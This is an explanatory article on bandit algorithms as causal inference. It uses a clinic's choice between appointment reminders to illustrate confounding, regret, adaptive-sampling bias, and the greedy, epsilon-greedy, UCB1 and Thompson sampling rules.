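# Bandit algorithms as causal inference

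## Bandit problems and the causal effect of an action

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list. Each action brings a reward whose average size is unknown and depends on the action, and the decision maker does not see what the other actions would have brought. In *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of the statistician who introduced the problem in its modern form, Lai and Siegmund (2018) trace the name to an imagined slot machine with two or more arms, each paying out at its own unknown rate. Researchers still call the actions "arms". A bandit algorithm chooses the actions, and companies and scientists use such algorithms to recommend products, direct web traffic and assign treatments.

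Each choice a bandit algorithm makes is an intervention, because the algorithm sets the action and then records the outcome. A run of the algorithm is therefore an experiment on the effects of its actions. It differs from a textbook experiment because the algorithm adjusts its choices as results come in and is designed to limit losses from poor choices during the run.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and will send each of them one of two appointment reminders, A or B. The attendance rate would be 0.5 if every patient got A and 0.6 if every patient got B, but the clinic knows neither rate. It sends the reminders one patient at a time, and we assume for simplicity that it learns whether each patient attended before it chooses the next patient's reminder. Attendance counts as a reward of 1 and a missed appointment as 0. The clinic needs an assignment rule, also called a policy, which uses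 the history of reminders and attendances to choose the next reminder or to set the probability of each. Tossing a fair coin for every patient is an assignment rule that ignores the history. If the probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, the assignment is adaptive.

### Potential outcomes and the treatment effect

Patient 1 gets reminder A and stays at home. Reminder B might have worked, but the clinic cannot go back and send it. Lattimore (2017), in *Learning how to act*, includes this limit in the definition of the bandit problem. In each round, the learner selects an arm and the world generates a reward for every arm, but the learner sees only the reward of the arm it selected.

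The unseen rewards are potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Patient $i$ has two of them, $Y_i(A)$ and $Y_i(B)$. If $W_i$ equals 1 when the clinic sends B and 0 when it sends A, the recorded outcome is

$$Y_i = W_i\,Y_i(B) + (1 - W_i)\,Y_i(A),$$

so the choice of reminder works as a switch between the two. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives the equation in this form along with the assumptions behind it. One patient's reminder must not affect another patient's attendance, which would fail if a couple shared a phone. And "reminder B" must be the same thing for everyone who gets it.

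The effect of B on patient $i$, relative to A, is $Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because one of the two outcomes is always missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. The first is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. Most people will accept that turning a light switch on and off shows them both outcomes for the same room. The assumption is less plausible for patients, since last month's reminder may have changed this month's habits. The second way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each individual. The mean of $Y(B) - Y(A)$ over a population equals the mean of $Y(B)$ minus the mean of $Y(A)$, and the two means can be estimated from different patients. This difference is the treatment effect, and for the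 reminders it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Average attendance rates don't show how individual patients would respond to each reminder. At one extreme, 50% of patients would attend with either reminder, 10% only with B, and 40% with neither. At the other, 10% would attend with either, 50% only with B, and 40% only with A. Both populations have attendance rates of 0.5 with A and 0.6 with B, so the clinic could not tell them apart however long it ran its experiment. Yet using B instead of A would cause nobody to miss an appointment in the first population and 40% of patients to miss one in the second.

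We can also choose which average to target. Most bandit theory treats 0.5 and 0.6 as fixed properties of a large population from which the patients are drawn at random. Ham, Bojinov and colleagues (2023), in *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits*, take the potential outcomes of the people in the experiment as given and average over those people alone. The effect is then well defined even if attendance drifts from week to week.

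### Setting an action and merely observing it

The clinic might hope to skip the experiment, because last year its staff sent both reminders and kept records. Suppose the staff thought B the more forceful of the two and sent it mostly to patients who tended to miss appointments:

| Kind of patient | Share of all patients | Attendance with A | Attendance with B | Share to whom staff sent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
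| Usually attends | 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Often misses | 50% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 80% |

B raises attendance by 0.1 in both groups, and the overall rates are still 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. But four in five of the patients who got B were unreliable, so the recorded attendance with B is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. Four in five of the patients who got A were reliable, so the recorded attendance with A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which makes B look worse by 0.14 even though it is the better reminder.

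The notation do(x) distinguishes the two questions. $E[Y \mid X = B]$ is the mean outcome among patients who happened to get B, here 0.48. $E[Y \mid do(X = B)]$ is the mean outcome if someone set the reminder to B for everybody, which is 0.6. They differ because a patient's reliability influenced both the reminder and the attendance. A common cause of the action and the outcome is called a confounder. More records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 0.48 and 0.62 more precise, without removing the confounding.

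Lattimore describes a case that Caruana and colleagues found in real data, where a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The prediction was accurate because doctors treated those patients aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died without that treatment.

A bandit algorithm avoids this problem as long as it actually controls the action. It chooses based on the history and perhaps a random draw, so the clerk's hunch about the patient doesn't affect the choice. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) explains that intervening on the action removes the hidden cause's influence on it, so feedback from interventions remains usable even where observational data are confounded. An arm's true mean reward is therefore an interventional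 quantity, which *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) writes as $\mu_i = E[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i)]$.

### Regret, exploration and exploitation

The gap of an arm is the best arm's true mean reward minus its own. Reminder A has a gap of 0.1 and reminder B, being the best, a gap of zero. Cumulative regret is the expected reward lost over the whole run compared with always using the best arm. (Some authors, Lattimore among them, call this expected version the pseudo-regret.) Each use of an arm costs its gap on average, so with two arms the sum is short:

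$$\text{cumulative regret} = \text{gap} \times \text{expected number of uses of the worse arm}.$$

If the clinic splits its patients equally, 5,000 of them get A and the regret is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 attendances. The clinic can expect 5,500 patients to come, compared with 6,000 if no one got A. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (2021) gives a similar example of a medical trial with 200 patients, where the expected number of successes is 80 under an equal split and 100 if everyone gets the better treatment.

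Always sending B has a regret of zero, and always sending A has a regret of 1,000. But on the first morning the clinic has no reason to prefer either plan, and it would never find one by following just one of them. A clinic that always sends B learns that about 60% of its patients come, but never learns that A would have done worse.

If the clinic tries each reminder once and then always sends whichever has the higher average attendance so far, it can get stuck with the worse one. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the patient who gets A attends and the patient who gets B does not. B's average is then zero, while A's can fall but never reaches zero because it includes one success. The clinic therefore sends A to all the remaining patients and loses about 1,000 attendances. This case alone adds 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 to the expected loss. *Conformal bandits* (2025) makes the more general point that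 always selecting the arm that looks best can give linear regret, meaning a loss that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Exploitation means using the arm that looks best now, and exploration means using an arm to learn more about it. If we explore too little, we may settle on A permanently. If we split patients equally between the arms, we keep exploring long after it is clear which arm is better, and we lose 0.05 attendances per patient throughout.

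### Thompson and Robbins

The statistician W. R. Thompson proposed a way of balancing the two in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. His method uses the results so far to calculate the probability that one treatment has the higher success rate, then gives that treatment to the same fraction of the next patients. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reproduces Thompson's formula and the ethical motive behind it, "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". In the unlucky start above, A had one success and B had one failure. If every attendance rate was equally plausible beforehand, the formula gives B a probability of 1/6 of being the better reminder. The clinic would therefore keep sending B to about one patient in six, and later results could correct the misleading start.

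In an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), in *Celebrating 70*, the statistician Don Berry points out that Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients for each treatment, more than a decade before the randomised clinical trial became established. This was not quite randomisation, but modern versions, known as Thompson sampling, draw the treatment at random with the calculated probability. The method gives fewer patients the inferior treatment only on average. When the treatments differ little, it can be more likely than equal randomisation to send patients to the inferior one, according to *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025).

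Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, stated the problem in general form. A player has a fixed number of tosses, chooses between two coins of unknown bias, and wins a dollar for every head. Robbins first tried the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. Applied to the reminders, this rule in the long run sends B to 5 patients in 9, for about 5,556 attendances and a loss of about 444. This is barely better than the equal split, because the clinic abandons the better reminder after a single missed appointment.

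Robbins's second rule uses the whole history. At preset times that become increasingly rare, the player tosses each coin regardless of the results. At all other times, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. The forced tosses never stop, so both averages approach the coins' true biases, and the coin with the higher average is eventually the better one. Because the forced tosses' share of all tosses shrinks towards zero, the average reward approaches that of the better coin, whatever the two biases are. This result describes only the limit, so we can't use it to calculate how much a clinic would lose on 10,000 patients.

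### Three goals that need different designs

Robbins wrote that in the coin problem "there is no terminal decision to make" and that the player has no interest in estimating the difference between the coins. Many people who run bandit algorithms do want to estimate such differences. Ham and colleagues mention an experiment on mice with skin cancer in which the researchers wanted both to assign the best treatment and to estimate how much better it was. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes a "control culture" whose task is to act in the world from an "inference culture" whose task is to understand it.

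The clinic could have three separate goals. If it wants as many of these 10,000 patients as possible to attend, it should measure cumulative regret and move to B as soon as the evidence allows.

It may instead want to pick the right reminder for later use. The measure is then simple regret, the expected shortfall of the arm recommended at the end of the experiment. Recommending A loses 0.1 attendances per future patient and recommending B loses none, so the simple regret is 0.1 times the probability of recommending A. With 50 patients on each reminder, A comes out ahead about 16% of the time (with ties settled by a coin flip), so the simple regret is 0.016. With 500 on each, A comes out ahead in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. If a hospital network is going to send the winner to a million people, a wrong recommendation loses 100,000 attendances, far more than the 500 lost to an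 equal split.

The third aim is to know the size of the effect, which matters if, say, B costs more to send and the network must decide whether B is worth the extra money. This aim involves three statistical terms. The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary across many repetitions of the experiment. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The false positive rate is the share of repetitions in which the analysis would indicate a difference if the two reminders in fact worked equally well.

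For a split decided in advance, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ patients on the two reminders, the standard error of the estimated effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n_A} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n_B}}.$$

The 1,000 patients who are almost always enough to pick the right reminder give a standard error of 0.031, so the 95% interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate. Such an interval could include effects as different as 0.04 and 0.16. Splitting all 10,000 patients equally narrows it to 0.02 either side. In the same 1952 paper, Robbins showed that the best way to divide a sample for estimating the difference is to sample each population in proportion to its standard deviation. Here that means 5,051 patients on A and 4,949 on B, which is nearly an equal split.

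The difference between picking the best arm and estimating the arms' effects grows with the number of arms. Suppose the clinic adds a reminder C with an attendance rate of 0.2. If it only wants to find the best reminder, it can drop C after a few dozen patients, as Lattimore's advice to concentrate on the plausibly optimal arms suggests. It has to keep sending C if it wants to know how much worse C is than B.

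Because the aims conflict, no single score can rank the designs. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares bandit rules with equal randomisation on several scores, including the expected number of successes, the share of patients on the best treatment, the false positive rate, the power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) and the bias of the estimated effect. In the reminder example, increasing the expected number of successes can greatly reduce precision. If the clinic sends A to only 100 patients and B to the other 9,900, it loses 10 attendances instead of the 500 lost with an equal split, but the standard error rises fivefold to 0.050 and the interval widens to about 0.1 either side of the estimate, nearly reaching zero. This standard error assumes that the clinic fixed the split in advance. A bandit algorithm chooses its split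 based on the outcomes, which can bias the plain average of each arm's rewards.

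## Drawing the causal graph of an adaptive experiment

A bandit algorithm avoids the confounding in last year's records, but it makes each reminder depend on whether earlier patients attended. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, helps identify when this dependence distorts a comparison.

### The graph over three rounds

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) draw a single round of the basic bandit problem with one arrow, from the action to the reward. If the algorithm receives a context before it chooses an action, the graph also has arrows from the context to the action and to the reward.

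Several rounds connect through the history. Let $S_t$ be what the clinic knows about patient $t$ beforehand (say, whether the patient has missed an appointment before), $W_t$ the reminder, $Y_t$ the attendance, and $H_t$ everything recorded before patient $t$. The arrows are then:

- Round 1: $S_1 \to W_1$, $S_1 \to Y_1$ and $W_1 \to Y_1$. There is no history yet.
- Round 2: the same three arrows among $S_2$, $W_2$ and $Y_2$. In addition, $S_1$, $W_1$ and $Y_1$ all point into $H_2$, and $H_2 \to W_2$.
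- Round 3: the same again, with $H_2$, $S_2$, $W_2$ and $Y_2$ pointing into $H_3$, and $H_3 \to W_3$.

Many rules also use a random draw, whose only outgoing arrow goes to the action. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) therefore writes the action as a function of the history, the context and a random seed.

Each arrow we leave out of the graph is an assumption. In a stationary problem, where each arm's rewards follow the same distribution throughout, no arrow runs from $H_3$ to $Y_3$. Patient 3 has a 0.6 chance of attending with B whether or not patients 1 and 2 attended. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, make this part of their problem definition by having the environment generate new, independent potential outcomes in every round.

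The graph also has no arrow from earlier reminders to the next patient's context. Qin and Russo assume that the experimenter's choice of arm can't affect later contexts. This assumption can fail in a medical trial. Proschan and Evans (2020) point out in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* that after a long run of assignments to one arm, a doctor can guess the next assignment and might turn patients away until one arrives who seems suited to that arm.

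### Open and blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It carries an association between its ends when it is open, but not when it is blocked. If a variable in the middle of a path causes at least one of its neighbours on the path, the path is open at that variable until the analyst holds the variable fixed by comparing only cases where it has the same value.

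By contrast, a collider (a variable where two arrows on the path meet) blocks the path until the analyst holds it, or one of its effects, fixed. Suppose the clinic phones patients if their reminder bounced or if they reported being ill. Bounced messages and illness are unrelated among patients in general, but among the patients the clinic phones, anyone whose reminder arrived must have been ill.

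Confounding occurs when there is an open back-door path, meaning one that enters the action through an arrow pointing at it. In last year's records that path was reminder ← reliability → attendance. In the adaptive experiment, the only arrows into $W_3$ come from $H_3$, $S_3$ and the random draw. The draw has no other connections, so every back-door path passes through $H_3$ or $S_3$ just before it reaches $W_3$, and holding both fixed blocks them all.

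This works even if some hidden cause lasts for several rounds. A flu outbreak that keeps both patient 2 and patient 3 at home creates the path $W_3 \leftarrow H_3 \leftarrow Y_2 \leftarrow$ flu $\to Y_3$. The path is open if the analyst ignores the history and blocked if the analyst holds it fixed. In symbols,

$$Y_t(w) \perp W_t \mid H_t, S_t,$$

which means that, given the history and context, the assignment is independent of the potential outcomes. It follows that

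$$E[Y_t(w) \mid H_t, S_t] = E[Y_t(w) \mid W_t = w, H_t, S_t] = E[Y_t \mid W_t = w, H_t, S_t].$$

The first step uses the independence. The second holds because the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the reminder sent. The left side concerns an intervention and the right side contains only recorded quantities, so we can identify the effect from the records.

Comparing patients with identical histories is impractical, because two reminders and two outcomes give over a million possible histories after only ten patients. But the clinic also knows the assignment probability, $e_t(w) = P(W_t = w \mid H_t, S_t)$. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) defines adaptive randomisation by requiring this probability to be a prespecified function of the history, which in that paper includes the current context. The clinic can therefore compute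 the probability from the algorithm's code, whereas for last year's records it would have to guess how the staff made their choices. Inverse probability weighting relies on knowing these probabilities because it divides outcomes by them.

Analysts need to take more care when the same patient gets several reminders whose effects carry over. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) gives a graph for this situation, in which the first reminder and the patient's unrecorded health both affect attendance at the first appointment. That attendance is therefore a collider, and holding it fixed when estimating the first reminder's effect on later attendance opens a path through the patient's health. But the analyst should hold first-appointment attendance fixed when estimating the second reminder's effect if the algorithm used it to choose that reminder. The appropriate condition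 is sequential conditional exchangeability, which means that each assignment is independent of the potential outcomes given what came before it.

### Two requirements

The argument fails if the analysis leaves out an input to the choice. If a clerk sometimes overrides the algorithm on a hunch, the graph needs an arrow from an unrecorded cause, and handling it requires separate methods. But an analyst can cause the same problem by ignoring an input that the system did record. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes a team whose system chooses recommendations using one feature of the user. At this stage the team can safely leave a second feature out of its model of clicks. The team then deploys a system that uses both features, decides that the second isn't worth the engineering effort, and goes back to the simpler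 model. The training data now come from the two-feature system, so the second feature influenced both the recommendation and the click.

In a simulated history with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell the day after this change. It recovered the next day because the new data came from a system that used only one feature. In a simulated A/B test where both versions learned from a shared log, the harm lasted as long as the test.

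The other requirement is positivity, which means that every arm in the comparison must have a positive probability of assignment. Li and Zhao require this for every arm in every round. If A has no chance of being sent given some history, the experiment yields no data on how patients respond to A after that history. Thompson sampling meets the requirement because the calculated probability that an arm is best never reaches zero. Robbins's rule does not, because the history determines which coin the player tosses.

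In a stationary problem, a zero probability of sending A in some rounds does less harm, because A's attendance rate is the same in every round. If the rates drift, the clinic can't learn A's rate in the weeks when it never sends A, unless it assumes something about how the weeks are related.

### Separating the assignment rule from the outcomes

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown attendance rates. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, factorise it into terms for the assignments and terms for the outcomes. Without contexts it is

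$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} e_t(w_t)\, q(y_t \mid w_t),$$

where $q(y \mid w)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ under reminder $w$, the same in every round. The assignment terms can depend on the history in any way at all. Arm means and treatment effects depend only on $q$.

Suppose the clinic uses Thompson sampling and considers every attendance rate equally plausible at the start. Patient 1 gets A and attends, patient 2 gets B and stays away, and patient 3 gets A and attends. The rule assigned these reminders with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 5/6. If the true attendance rates are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the likelihood is

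$$\left(\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac56\right) \times \mu_A (1 - \mu_B)\, \mu_A = \tfrac{5}{36}\, \mu_A^2 (1 - \mu_B).$$

If the clinic had tossed a fair coin each time and obtained the same records, the factor in front would be 1/8 instead of 5/36. The rest of the likelihood would be identical, so the same rates would make the data most probable. A Bayesian analysis, which combines the likelihood with prior beliefs, would also give the same result. Proschan and Evans oppose adaptive assignment in trials but accept that Bayesian methods handle it seamlessly.

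Standard errors, bias and false positive rates do depend on the assignment rule, because the rule affects how often each possible set of records would occur if the experiment were repeated.

### Bias without confounding

In an experiment with two patients, the clinic sends patient 1 reminder A, which has a true attendance rate of 0.5. If patient 1 attends, the clinic also sends A to patient 2. Otherwise, it sends patient 2 reminder B. Neither choice depends on anything about the patient who receives the reminder, so neither round is confounded.

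Half the time patient 1 stays away, and A finishes with one use and an average of 0. The other half of the time A is used twice, and because the first use was a success, its expected average is 0.75. The overall expected average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5.

The graph contains the path $Y_1 \to H_2 \to W_2 \to$ number of uses of A, so the final count is a descendant (a direct or indirect effect) of patient 1's attendance. A's average divides by this count, so an early success is averaged with a later result, while an early failure is not. The total number of successes is not biased in this way. A's expected total is 0.75 from an expected 1.5 uses, and 0.75/1.5 is exactly 0.5. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove in general that an arm's expected total equals its true mean times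 its expected number of uses. The bias arises only when the total is divided by the number of uses, because both are random and they are related, and its size and sign depend on the rule.

Holding the count fixed doesn't remove the bias, because it selects runs by their outcomes. Lattimore simulated a single arm with a success rate of 0.2, stopping each run when the average exceeded 0.3 or after 100 draws. The mean of the final averages was 0.439. Among the runs that reached 100 draws, it was 0.185, because runs with early successes had tended to stop sooner.

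An early trial of ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates an infant's blood outside the body, shows how much this can matter. The trial was designed to assign more infants to whichever treatment was doing better. Eleven infants received ECMO and survived, and one received the standard treatment and died. As Proschan and Evans recount, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the treatments were equally good) is about 0.62 if the analyst treats the group sizes as fixed and 0.051 otherwise. The ECMO group grew so large because the infants already in it had survived, so treating the group sizes as fixed discards evidence in favour of ECMO.

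### Calendar time as a confounder

Now suppose that two reminders, D and E, work equally well, but that attendance with either is 0.4 in a snowy first week and 0.6 in a mild second week. The clinic splits its patients equally in week one. D happens to get a few lucky results, so the rule gives it 90% of the patients in week two. Leaving the luck itself aside and using the true rates, the expected results are:

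| | Week one | Week two | Both weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder D | 20 of 50 attend (0.4) | 54 of 90 attend (0.6) | 74 of 140 attend (0.53) |
| Reminder E | 20 of 50 attend (0.4) | 6 of 10 attend (0.6) | 26 of 60 attend (0.43) |

Pooling the weeks makes reminder D appear better than E by almost 0.1, although the two are equally good. The week affects attendance directly and affects the reminder through the assignment rule, so pooling leaves the path reminder ← week → attendance open. Week two supplies 64% of D's patients but only 17% of E's. Comparing the reminders within each week blocks the path, and the difference is then zero in both weeks.

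A bandit algorithm that relies on pooled averages can also reinforce its own mistake. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketer who used Thompson sampling to test a new message against the current one. After day 8 the algorithm sent most of the traffic to the current message, which had the higher pooled average, even though the new message had the higher daily average on most days. In the paper's other marketing experiments, which split traffic evenly, performance commonly changed from day to day, while the gaps between messages were steadier. Comparisons within days are therefore meaningful even where no message has a fixed success rate.

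The effect of a time trend depends on its size and on the allocation rule. The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports simulations of 100 patients in which two equally good treatments improved over time. As the improvement grew from zero to 0.24, the false positive rate of a rule designed to benefit patients rose from 0.05 to almost 0.25. The rate for a rule that produced milder imbalances stayed just above 0.05 throughout.

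Qin and Russo explain that constant assignment probabilities prevent the problem because time then no longer affects the choice of arm. The split need not be equal. If D had received 90% of the patients in both weeks, both pooled averages would be 0.5 in expectation.

After an adaptive experiment, comparing within periods removes the confounding but reduces precision. For D and E, the standard error of the averaged weekly differences is about 0.095, compared with 0.069 if the clinic had split its patients equally in both weeks. Proschan and Evans give a more extreme example, a trial that assigns patients 9 to 1 in its first half and 1 to 9 in its second. Estimating the effect separately in each half and averaging gives about 2.8 times the variance of an equal split, so the trial would need about 2.8 times as many patients for the same power.

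The assignment rule can also account for time during the experiment. Qin and Russo treat the day as a context and modify Thompson sampling to estimate how each arm would perform over the whole population of days. They simulated a week-long experiment with 100 users a day, in which the day of the week affected rewards. By the end of the week, their version could pick a nearly optimal arm, while ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats all days alike, did not gather the information needed to choose well.

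## Choosing a rule for assigning actions

Suppose that after 20 patients, 9 of the 15 who got reminder A have attended, and 2 of the 5 who got reminder B. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so B looks worse even though it is the better reminder. B's true attendance rate is 0.6, and at that rate two or fewer patients attend in about 32% of samples of five. The clinic's choice of reminder for patient 21 depends on how its assignment rule accounts for B's average coming from only five patients.

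### The greedy rule

The greedy rule always uses the arm with the highest average to date, so patient 21 gets A. The clinic would return to B only if A's average fell to 0.4. Since A's true rate is 0.5, there is a less than 10% chance of this ever happening. If it doesn't happen, the clinic sends A to all 9,980 remaining patients and can expect to lose 998 attendances.

Starting with a single trial of each arm is even riskier, especially with many arms. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows that if any arm succeeds on its first trial, the greedy rule permanently abandons every arm whose first trial failed.

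More initial trials reduce this risk but don't remove it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, after a fixed number of initial trials per arm, the chance of never returning to the better arm is at least on the order of the gap. People can also produce this failure without any algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who each choose what looks best to them. Together they behave like the greedy rule, and all but a few may end up choosing the worse arm.

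### Exploring on a schedule or at random

Explore-then-commit sets aside some patients for exploration. The clinic sends each of them A or B with equal probability, then sends everyone else the reminder with the higher average. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, note that people who test websites use this rule extensively and call it A/B testing.

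If the clinic had set aside only the first 20 patients, it would now commit to A. A longer exploration phase makes this mistake less likely, but the clinic needs to know the total number of patients in advance to choose the right length. Exploring with 1,000 patients makes sense if 9,000 others will benefit from the result, but not if the clinic has only 1,000 patients in total. Explore-then-commit can also fail when attendance rates change, because the clinic collects no data on the abandoned arm after the first phase.

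Epsilon-greedy spreads its exploration over the whole run. For each patient, the clinic picks a reminder at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks the one with the higher average. The clinic sets only $\varepsilon$ in advance. If it is 0.1, patient 21 gets A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, since half of the random picks also choose A.

These random picks will eventually reveal that B is better. But with a constant $\varepsilon$, the clinic goes on sending A to 5% of patients after that, which costs 50 attendances per 10,000 patients for as long as the programme runs. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoid this by making $\varepsilon$ shrink:

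$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{1, \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\right\}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current patient, $K$ is the number of arms, $c$ is a tuning constant and $d$ is a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms. With $c = 5$ and $d = 0.1$, the clinic would choose entirely at random for the first 1,000 patients, and $\varepsilon$ would fall to 0.1 by patient 10,000.

When Auer and colleagues compared several rules on seven simulated problems, a well-tuned version of this one almost always did best. However, no single value of $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance fell quickly when the tuning was poor. They also set $d$ to the true gap, which a clinic comparing its reminders would not know.

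Neither version of epsilon-greedy accounts for how uncertain each average is. In its random rounds, the rule is as likely to pick an arm it has tried 1,000 times as one it has tried five times. Permanent exploration is still useful when attendance rates drift, though, because a reminder that was worse last year may now be better.

### UCB1

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The UCB1 rule, which Auer and colleagues introduced, gives a bonus to arms with few trials. Its steps are:

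1. Send each reminder once.
2. Before each later patient, calculate an index for each reminder:

$$\text{index} = \text{arm average} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of patients so far and $n$ is the number who got that reminder.

3. Send the reminder with the higher index.

After 20 patients, A's index is 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and B's is 0.4 + 1.09 = 1.49, so patient 21 gets B.

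The bonus comes from a bound on how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For $n$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the average falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most $t^{-4}$, which is 1 in 160,000 when $t$ is 20. Each arm's index is therefore very likely to exceed its true rate, and UCB1 picks the arm with the highest index. If the index for B is too optimistic, trying B corrects it. If patients 21 and 22 both got B and stayed away, the indices would become 1.24 for A and 1.23 for B, and the clinic would switch to A. An unused arm's bonus grows slowly with $\ln t$, so the clinic would return to B later.

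The clinic can run UCB1 without knowing the gap or the number of patients, but it needs to know the range of the rewards. If it measured rewards in dollars from 0 to 100 without rescaling them, a bonus of about 1 would hardly matter and the rule would become almost greedy.

The bound holds for every distribution between 0 and 1, which makes it loose. Both indices above exceed 1, an impossible attendance rate. Auer and colleagues also tried UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the 2 in the bonus with an upper estimate of the arm's variance, capped at 1/4. UCB1-Tuned gives A an index of 0.82 and B one of 0.79, so patient 21 would get A. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

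### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling represents uncertainty about each attendance rate as a probability distribution. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the following steps:

1. Choose a prior for each reminder, meaning a distribution that describes beliefs before the experiment. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
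2. Before each patient, draw one rate at random from each reminder's current distribution.
3. Send the reminder with the higher draw.
4. Add 1 to that reminder's first parameter if the patient attends, or to its second if the patient stays away.

With these priors, the distributions after 20 patients are Beta(10, 7) for A and Beta(3, 4) for B. Their means are 0.59 and 0.43, but B's distribution is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.17 compared with 0.12. B's draw will therefore sometimes be the higher one. The probability of this is also the probability, given the data and the priors, that B is the better reminder. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, derives an exact expression for it. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two parameters of each distribution, and $F(x, y)$ for $(x-1)!\,(y-1)!/(x+y-1)!$, we have

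$$P(\mu_B > \mu_A) = \sum_{i=0}^{a_B - 1} \frac{F(a_A + i,\; b_A + b_B)}{(b_B + i)\, F(1+i,\; b_B)\, F(a_A,\; b_A)}.$$

The three terms are 0.043, 0.083 and 0.103, so patient 21 gets B with probability 0.229, a little more than one time in five.

Russo and colleagues show how this directs exploration towards actions whose success rates are uncertain. In their example, one action has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5, the same record as reminder B. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third actions have the same average success rate, but only the third has a realistic chance of being the best. Epsilon-greedy would explore these two equally often.

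Exploration also declines as data accumulate. Suppose the clinic had ten times as many patients and the same averages, with 90 attendances in 150 for A and 20 in 50 for B. Thompson sampling would send B less than 1% of the time. UCB1 would choose A, with an index of 0.87 against 0.86 for B, while epsilon-greedy would still send B to 5% of patients.

A poor prior can stop exploration too soon. If the clinic starts convinced that B's rate is about 0.3, it might give B a Beta(30, 70) prior, which carries as much weight as 100 earlier patients. After the same 20 patients, the probability of assigning B is about 1% instead of 23%. The clinic then rarely collects the data on B that would correct its mistake.

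*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes the effect of a poor prior in a problem with two arms and two candidate descriptions of their rewards. When the prior gives the true description a small probability $p$, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$. Reducing $p$ from 0.5 to 0.005 can therefore increase the worst-case regret about tenfold.

An appendix to *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contains a more extreme case. A safe arm has a known success rate of 1/2. A risky arm has a true rate of 3/4, but the prior gives that rate a probability of only $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of ever trying the risky arm is about 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is 1/4 per round.

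A uniform prior is safer for the clinic, although it ignores useful information if past campaigns give a good idea of plausible rates. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success rates mostly below 5%. Thompson sampling learned more slowly with uniform priors than with priors that matched the distributions they had drawn the rates from.

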